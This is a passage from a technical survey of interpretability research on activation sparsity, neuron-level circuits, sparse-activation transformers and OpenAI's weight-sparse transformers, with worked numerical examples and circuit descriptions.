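Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a cause that could act in deep networks and throughout training. It starts with the jitter in the weights that comes from using a small random batch of examples for each update. This jitter tends to push the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and into flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

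A small change to the early layers' weights alters the activations that later layers receive. If the loss hardly rises, the later layers must tolerate small changes in their input. Peng, Qi and colleagues call this implicit adversarial robustness, by analogy with a classifier's resistance to images altered slightly to fool it.

An MLP block can become more tolerant by silencing neurons. The sensitivity of the loss to the block's input x is

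s = Wᵀ(g ⊙ γ)

Here gᵢ is how much the loss changes with hᵢ, γᵢ is the slope of the activation function at neuron i, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. ReLU has a slope of 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one, so s is a weighted sum of the active neurons' rows of W. If the terms in this sum have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the squared length of s is proportional to the number of active neurons. Going from 1,536 active neurons to 83, as in an average layer of T5, would divide the squared length by more than 18.

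There are other ways to make s small, such as shrinking the weights or the entries of g, or combining the rows of W so that they cancel. Peng, Qi and colleagues argue that these are unlikely, partly because weights tend to grow during training. Their best evidence is an experiment that separates a zero slope from a zero output, which always occur together in ReLU. When networks were trained with activation functions designed for this purpose, their neurons moved to where the slope was zero but the output was not, so activations became dense. This suggests that training favours low sensitivity, which a ReLU network achieves by having silent neurons. The argument also fits the experiments on random data, since batches of noise make the weights jitter too.

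The formal results cover only fully connected networks with LayerNorm. They extend to transformers only if training also adds noise to the weights or uses an equivalent disturbance, such as dropout, which switches off random units. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), a newer version of the account, cites some independent evidence for it: training methods designed to find flat minima have a stronger bias towards sparse activations.

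### Sparsity without exact zeros

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU with a smooth function inside a gated block:

h = (W_u x) ⊙ SiLU(W_g x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For z = −5, SiLU gives −0.03, while ReLU gives 0. Nearly every entry of h is therefore nonzero, but many are close to zero, so researchers ask how many they can remove without harming the model.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) used a top-p rule, which keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a share p of the total and sets the rest to zero. For activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 10, p = 0.9 keeps the first three and gives a sparsity of 50%. They then raised the sparsity to find what they call the critical sparsity, the highest level at which a model kept at least 99%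 of its original accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons left per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | about 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | about 5,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | about 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | about 9,500 |

Critical sparsity generally rose with model size, but Qwen2.5 3B reached 71%, more than the 32B version. As in T5, the larger Gemma model needed a smaller share of its neurons but a larger number of them. Critical sparsity also varied between tasks and between versions of a model. The version of Gemma 3 27B trained to follow instructions reached 84%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to only 8 of the 128 MLP blocks in a layer, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove many activations even inside the chosen blocks.

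These percentages are not comparable with T5's 2.7%, because T5 produces its zeros itself, whereas critical sparsity measures how well a model tolerates zeros that a researcher imposes. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since a rule tuned to each layer might remove more. For interpretability, however, the figures may be too high, because an average loss of 1% could hide a much larger loss on a rare behaviour that depends on the small activations the rule deletes.

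### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Even 3,400 neurons per layer are far too many to examine individually, but most of them may be irrelevant to any one behaviour, so researchers can look for the few that matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit made of neurons need not be much larger than one made of SAE features. Researchers have usually searched among SAE features because they assumed that neuron circuits would be much larger.

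The main experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The test had four versions, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for checking it. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by estimating how much each one contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They compared the usual method, Integrated Gradients, with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model. Integrated Gradients moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the slope of the preference along the way. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for the current input, calculates the slope, and multiplies it by the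 difference between the neuron's two activations.

They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and ran the same two ablation tests as Gao and colleagues, also using averages. If m is the strength of the preference for the correct verb, the score for the first test, which ablates everything outside the circuit, is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none)/(m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when averages replace every neuron. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. In the second test, which ablates only the circuit, the same measure should fall to 0.

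With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, roughly matching SAE features. With Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. Using the activations h instead of the block's output y improved results even more. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of y, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. This makes sense because h has a privileged basis and y does not. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

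The figure of 200 measures something different from either activation sparsity or weight sparsity, as the counts for Llama 3.1 8B make clear:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurons with an activation of exactly zero | almost none |
| Neurons one can set to zero on an input while keeping 99% of benchmark accuracy | 52% |
| Neurons needed for subject–verb agreement | about 200 |
| Weights equal to zero | almost none |

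The model has 458,752 neurons in its 32 layers, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the text, so 200 is a tiny share. But neurons outside the circuit can still fire. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every sentence is left out because replacing its activation with the average changes nothing. A silent neuron can also belong to the circuit. If a neuron fires after singular subjects but not after plural ones, replacing its zero after "The secretaries" with an average would push the model towards "has".

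A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness. Each edge is an estimate of how much one neuron affects another on particular inputs, and many paths through the model's dense weights can contribute to it.

The circuits can still yield a readable explanation of a computation. In a second experiment, the instruction-following version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting the strength of each group changed the top answer, except for the group representing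 the general idea of a state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

This is good causal evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, but the clear explanation covers only 23 of the 257. Individual neurons can also be hard to describe. In the agreement test with "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron activated positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

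## A transformer trained so that only a few neurons fire

Ordinary training does not reward a neuron for having a single meaning that people can describe, and some of the most important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B respond to odd mixtures of words. Researchers can try to change this by building a model in which only a few neurons can fire strongly at once.

### An early attempt with soft sparsity

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried an activation function called SoLU:

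SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Here x is the list of sums that the neurons in a layer receive. Softmax turns these sums into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) also has length 4, but each neuron keeps only a quarter of its value, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature on a single neuron therefore passes through almost intact, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

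The team trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which activation function the model used. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it raised the share from 33% to 42%.

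On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after it removed this penalty, but also gave spread-out features a way back. Softmax divides every entry by the same total, and LayerNorm's rescaling cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ eˣ)

A feature can therefore be represented by small activations that the LayerNorm scales back up before the next weight matrix. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it, although this check was informal and not blinded.

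Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly believe they understood the whole layer. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations can share one meaning while its weak ones do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists the LayerNorm problem as SoLU's main limitation.

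### Why a strict cap can leave neurons polysemantic

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried much stricter sparsity in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint makes superposition impossible, but they found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They blamed the loss that language models minimise, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next token, and that the model has one neuron that either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires on both A and B gives better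 predictions, because the model always has to guess between just two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse training could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, one in which each neuron has a single meaning. They turned instead to SAEs, whose squared-error loss does not necessarily reward sharing neurons between features. But their example has only one neuron for four features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own, and the loss would fall to zero. Widening a layer should therefore weaken the incentive to share neurons, though perhaps never remove it, because real text has an enormous number of features.

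### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined a strict cap with very wide layers. Their model has five layers and 256 residual channels, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP block computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

With SoLU, features can survive in small activations that rescaling then enlarges. TopK prevents this by setting activations below the cap to exactly zero.

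The researchers trained 35 models, combining seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no cap. The final loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while doubling K lowers it by only 1.0%. A reduction in K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for it.

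Extra width helps only if the neurons are used. With 16,384 neurons and K = 8, nearly 23% were dead, even though training regularly reset neurons that rarely fired. Korznikov and colleagues therefore chose 8,192 neurons and K = 8 for their main model, in which 3.5% were dead. An uncapped model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text equally well. The researchers suggest that the modest trade-off between width and K could make large interpretable models practical, but five-layer models trained on children's stories are weak evidence for that.

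To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each one from the texts that activated it most strongly. It then used only the description to judge which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. The results are averages over 100 random neurons:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Cap on active neurons | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
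| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The third row matters most because it shows that width alone accounts for little of the improvement. The table would have been more useful with an untrained Sparse Transformer, because Heap and colleagues' results on random networks suggest that a high score may partly reflect the sparsity of text itself.

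The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises, planning verbs or the lesson at the end of a story. Weak activations fit these concepts less well. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash that introduces a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its peak strength, it also fires on words such as "that" and "it" in sentences where no surprising object follows. A cap of eight removes small activations only when eight larger ones exist, so a neuron can still have a second, weaker meaning.

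### Small circuits for single predictions

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. To find the circuit behind this prediction, Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to the circuit step by step. They then ran the two usual ablation tests. In the first, they set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to zero, and in the second, they set only the circuit's neurons to zero.

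Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability. Some neurons in the first layer fire on the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a named character or to hunger, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat". When the researchers multiplied the hunger neuron's activation by −5, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. Removing all 11 neurons left about 20% of the original probability, whereas removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

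The team repeated the search on 15 more prompts, allowing up to 50 neurons for each. Of the 16 prompts in total, 15 had a circuit that kept at least 95% of the probability, with a median size of 12 neurons. But the second test often gave much worse results:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |
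| eat | 11 | 20% |
| chase | 13 | 47% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | about 90% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them has little effect because other neurons can produce the same word. Even removing an expanded circuit of 20 neurons left 62% of the probability. Testing only whether the three neurons are sufficient would therefore give a very short explanation that left out most of the mechanism.

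The cap helps keep these circuits small. At most 40 neurons can be active at each token across the five layers, so a ten-token prompt has at most 400 activations to search. Small circuits also exist without a cap. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. The two figures are hard to compare, since Arora and colleagues tested hundreds of sentences and replaced neurons' activations with their averages instead of zero. Korznikov and colleagues don't report circuit sizes for their own dense models, which would have been the natural comparison. The description scores are therefore better evidence for the benefit of sparse training than the circuit sizes.

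### Testing SAEs and transcoders against known neurons

The Sparse Transformer is built so that each MLP block outputs a sum of at most eight known vectors, the columns of V_out that belong to the active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues used the third layer to test whether two methods could recover those vectors.

The SAE reconstructed the block's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the block's input. Both had 8,192 latents, of which eight could be active, as in the real layer. For each neuron, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between its column of V_out and any learned vector, then averaged these similarities over all neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would be about 0.24, so the SAE had recovered the neurons only loosely.

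The SAE failed even though the data had exactly the structure that an SAE assumes. This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, because the SAE's reconstruction was not exact. Its error was 3.8% of the output's variance, compared with 1% for the transcoder, and many imperfect codes can achieve an error that low.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method is trained to reproduce. An SAE can use any set of directions that reconstructs the output sparsely, whereas a transcoder must also predict from the input when each direction should appear. This supports Chughtai and Bushnaq's warning that features of the activations may not be features of the model.

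The transcoder had an advantage because it used the same equation as the layer it was copying. It still scored higher when the researchers changed K to 4 or 16 or replaced the TopK rule with two alternatives, so an exact match was not essential. But all these transcoders were wide and sparse like the layer, unlike the MLP blocks of an ordinary model, so the size of the transcoder's lead may not carry over to those blocks. Even under these favourable conditions, the score of 0.709 was well short of 1.

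### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same sparse layer, which has eight times as many. The dense block reproduced the layer's output with an error of 7.8%.

When the activation of every dense neuron was averaged over the inputs on which a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. These counts are consistent, because 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each make 163,840 links, or 160 for each dense neuron.

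One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which fired on "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The dense neurons' weights also reflected such mixtures. A weighted average of the matching sparse neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's output vector, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches.

The figure of 150 may be somewhat too high because up to eight sparse neurons fire together. A dense neuron that responds to one of them is also active when the others fire, so it may appear to represent them as well. In line with this, sparse neurons that often fired together had more similar sets of dense neurons. The experiment still provides good evidence that fitting many sparse features into fewer neurons makes those neurons polysemantic, as the superposition account predicts. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models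 become polysemantic for this reason, since they learn from text and not by copying a sparse layer.

### What the sparse neurons leave unexplained

A readable neuron in the Sparse Transformer still has 512 weights, 256 for reading and 256 for writing, and training pushes none of them to exactly zero. Each pair of layers therefore has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, virtual weights between its neurons. The connections in the "eat" circuit are influences between neurons on that one prompt. Another sentence about hunger might connect some of the same neurons to different ones, and a reader couldn't tell which from the "eat" circuit.

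The individual weights are not easy to interpret either. Korznikov and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors for words the model can predict. For the neuron that fires on the lesson at the end of a story, the best matches include "day" and "that", which make sense after "learned a lesson". Its input weights match the embeddings of "Notes", "revival" and "Bernstein", which are unrelated to lessons. A third-layer neuron's input includes the output of earlier layers, so comparing its input weights directly with word embeddings reveals little.

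The circuits also leave out attention. Seven words follow "hungry" in the prompt, and only attention heads can carry information about that word to the last position. The researchers left all the heads running in both tests, so the 11 neurons are enough only when combined with attention that the circuit does not describe. The circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models include attention and work across a whole task.

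### Sparse activity in larger models

Several teams have trained larger models with sparse activity, placing the cap in different parts of the network. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the residual channels, keeping 64 of 1,024 in all but the last two of 24 layers. This lets a researcher follow one concept along the same channel through many layers. Perplexity rose from 11.8 to 15.0, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 56% to 31%, not far above guessing, though the paper describes the loss in performance as modest.

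In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) used a small gating network to select eight neurons from each of several large pools. The neurons have no activation function, so the block is linear once the gating network has chosen them. In models with up to four billion parameters, this design predicted text better than ordinary MLP blocks trained with the same amount of computation. But Schug tested interpretability only in a four-layer TinyStories model, so it is unclear whether the larger models are also easier to understand.

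In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) studied cost and interpretability in models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP block, they inserted a bottleneck that replaces the dense input with a combination of 48 features chosen from 32,768. The MLP block receives only this combination, so it cannot use any feature outside those 48.

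Learning a separate set of 32,768 directions for every layer would have raised the larger model from 1.3 to 4.5 billion parameters. The parity bottleneck avoids this by calculating most directions from the feature's number. Feature 4,097, for example, is 1000000000001 in binary. For each channel, a small fixed table selects some of the binary digits. If they contain an even number of ones, the feature's entry for that channel is +1/√d, where d is the number of channels; otherwise it is −1/√d. Selecting the first and last digits of 1000000000001 gives a positive entry, while selecting only the first gives a negative one. The table comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two directions are almost perpendicular. With 2,048 channels, their absolute cosine similarity is at most about 0.04.

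Finding the active features also takes little compute. The first 2,048 features are the channels themselves, and the bottleneck keeps the 16 with the largest values. It then scores only the features linked to those 16 and keeps 32 more.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as a dense model to reach a similar loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. The same calculation gives a factor of about 14 for the smaller model. Both figures are far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimate for weight-sparse transformers.

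The benefits for interpretability were mixed. The bottleneck's features showed almost no absorption, the problem in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short". Researchers also needed to edit fewer bottleneck features than SAE latents to change the model's answer in three standard tests. But the bottleneck features had a lower description score, 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE trained on a dense model. Positive and negative activations of one feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues counted them as two features.

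The bottleneck makes it possible to see what an MLP block receives, but not what the block does with it. Inside the block, the weights are as dense as in an ordinary transformer. Every feature after the first 2,048 has a nonzero entry in all 2,048 channels, so any one of them can affect every neuron in the block. Attention heads still read the dense residual stream, because placing the bottleneck before them made the features harder to interpret.

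## A transformer trained with almost all weights at zero

Each neuron in the Sparse Transformer still has 512 weights, so even when we know when a neuron fires, it is hard to explain why. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead of the activations. Their weight-sparse transformers are small language models in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

### Keeping only the largest weights

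The transformers were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code that OpenAI's models had generated, 10 billion of them deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the transformers have 2,048 residual channels.

In each training step, a standard optimiser called AdamW first adjusts all the weights, including those at zero. The training program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.90, −0.05, 0 and 0, and the program keeps two. If the optimiser changes them to 0.88, −0.04, 0.06 and 0.01, the program keeps 0.88 and 0.06. The third connection has replaced the second, so training selects the connections as well as their strengths.

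Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights allowed (L0) falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The optimiser's step size grows in proportion to 1/√L0, so it is about 32 times as large when only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Without this adjustment, reducing L0 gradually did not help. Each neuron also keeps at least four nonzero weights to reduce the number of dead neurons, though the team is unsure whether it would use this rule again.

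Because the number of nonzero weights is fixed, researchers can widen a model without adding connections. The same number of connections is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer on average.

The model keeps one dense part, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 entries (about 4.2 million) that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. The models also allow at most one in four activations to be nonzero at each type of node, a mild limit that improved the results a little.

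### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a loop with "in" after "for" or with a colon after "while". In a third, it must remember whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

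To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave each node i a mask parameter τᵢ and replaced its activation xᵢ with

H(τᵢ)xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training data, and H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A node with a positive τᵢ works normally, while one with a negative τᵢ is stuck at its average. The model's weights stay fixed, and a second round of training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

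task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

H is flat except for one jump, so the optimiser cannot use its slope. The team calculated gradients with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. They then searched for the number of nodes that gave a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They found much smaller circuits this way than by ranking the nodes on their estimated individual effects.

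The mask is the same for every prompt and every position in the text, so a circuit has to work for a whole task, unlike the 11 neurons that predicted "eat" after a single sentence in the Sparse Transformer. But Gao and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and task over 256 pruning runs. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores to correct their calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

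### Smaller circuits at a high cost

The main comparison is between a weight-sparse model and a dense model that predict Python code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

Measuring circuit size by counting edges favors sparse models. If a circuit contains 20 channels and 20 neurons that read them, a dense model has 400 edges between the two groups, even if most of them don't matter. The count is reasonable for someone who has to explain every connection, but a 16-fold difference in edges doesn't mean that the sparse model used one sixteenth as many units.

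In a comparison of models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, the average circuit had hundreds or thousands of edges. Making the weights sparser without changing the model's width gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

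It is unclear how far this method can scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

The other obstacle is that training and running the sparse models takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as comparable dense models. Skipping the multiplications by zero saves only some of the time, because the fastest circuits in a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. A program must therefore either skip the zeros on the slower part of the chip or use the faster part and spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero.

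Training is also wasteful because any weight at zero may become nonzero at the next step, so the optimiser has to calculate and store numbers for every weight. Gao and colleagues list several ways that better software could reduce this waste, but they expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore rule out using the method to train a frontier model or to interpret one fully.

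### How a model closes a string

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand and changing activations to check their descriptions of how the circuit worked. The clearest of the three closes strings. A string opened with `print("` has to end with `")`, and one opened with `print('` has to end with `')`. The tokeniser treats the parenthesis and the quotation mark as one token.

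The embedding of `('` writes to residual channel 205, and the embedding of `("` writes to channel 207. In the first MLP block, neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and so detects single quotes, while neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive after either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 becomes positive after a double quote and negative after a single quote, so it records the type.

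The next step is in the eleventh layer (number 10, counting from zero), where an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and the best matches get most of the attention. The head then copies a weighted average of the values at those positions. Here the key comes from channel 985 and the value from channel 460. The query is a positive constant, so the head gives an opening quote a high score whatever the current position. If the score is 8 at the quote and 0 at 19 other tokens, for example, the quote gets 99.4% of the attention.

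The head writes the copied value to channel 83 at the final position. A positive value there favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges to the next part |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP block reads channels 205 and 207 | 2 | 2 |
| Neurons 2790 and 863 | 2 | 4 |
| First MLP block writes to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | none |
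| Attention head reads channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 2 |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 1 |
| Attention head writes to channel 83 | 1 | none |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

No weight lies between writing a number to a channel and reading it later, because the residual stream carries the number forward. The query has no incoming edge because it is constant. The researchers checked this by fixing the query at one value on all the training text, which raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero.

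The most encouraging result is that the circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel) have only 41 edges in total, 9 of which are in the circuit. In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels, the same four components would have 16,384. Someone who started from these components without knowing the task could examine all 41 edges and might well find the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this would work, but they did not try it.

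They also checked whether the nodes represented the same things outside the task. Across the training text, channel 83's output from this head was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. This was a hand-picked example, and some of the circuit's other nodes were less consistent.

### A miscount that the circuit predicted

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or, if nested inside another list, `]]`. The researchers' explanation of this circuit is less complete, but it passed a harder test by leading them to errors they had not known about.

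The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head adds them to form a value that is positive at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so no position matches better than any other and the head averages the value over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket has value v, and the text contains b of them among n tokens, the result is roughly

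depth signal = v × b/n

The head writes this signal to channel 1249, and a head in layer 4 uses it as a query. If the signal is strong enough, the layer 4 head writes to channel 1079 and the model predicts `]]`. Otherwise, the layer 4 head attends to a learned default that carries no information.

Dividing by n is a flaw. Suppose that v is 1 and the switch turns on above 0.06:

| Text so far | b/n | Prediction |
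|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 20 tokens | 1/20 = 0.05 | `]` (correct) |
| Nested list, 20 tokens | 2/20 = 0.10 | `]]` (correct) |
| Nested list, 50 tokens | 2/50 = 0.04 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[`, 25 tokens | 2/25 = 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the real model. As they lengthened a nested list towards 70 elements, the signal on channel 1249 weakened and the probability of `]]` fell with it, until the model predicted `]` instead. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error, with the model predicting `]]` where `]` was correct. They ran the long-list test on the unpruned model, so the result is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although other mechanisms could have the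 same weakness.

The published diagram makes this circuit look simpler than it is, showing only 7 nodes and 4 edges. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers judged many of these parts redundant and strengthened two of the remaining nodes to make up for removing them. They warn that this kind of adjustment can hide superposition, though their checks suggested it was harmless here. They also doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

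The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, using two attention heads in sequence. When the code defines the variable, the first head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again later, the second head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues present this explanation as partial.

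Sparse weights don't guarantee that a node has a simple meaning. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. Channel 1249 has one clear meaning, but its strength differs for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a full explanation has to account for its strength as well as when it is active. When the team forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, many tasks still worked, but the results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights generally performed better under this constraint, although their circuits were larger, so the sparsest weights do not give the simplest nodes by every measure. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that large parts of these models' computation remain unexplained.

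### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models would be more useful if researchers could use them to explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with bridges between a dense model and a sparse one. Each bridge sits before an attention or MLP block and has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's activations, and a decoder that converts them back. A bridge resembles an SAE whose latents are the channels of a working model.

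The sparse model and the bridges train together. One part of the loss penalises inaccurate translations. Two others apply to hybrid models, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. These parts penalise differences between the hybrid models' predictions and the dense model's.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed the channel that represents the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model, as if the string had begun with a single quote instead of a double one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" had a weaker effect.

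These results show that a linear map can connect the two models' representations of the type of quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes the type with the same small circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They hope to train bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

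### When pruning finds a circuit the model does not use

The mask procedure searches for a small set of nodes that can do the task, but such a set may exist even if the complete model does the task another way. Jacob Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer models on short English stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights were nonzero.

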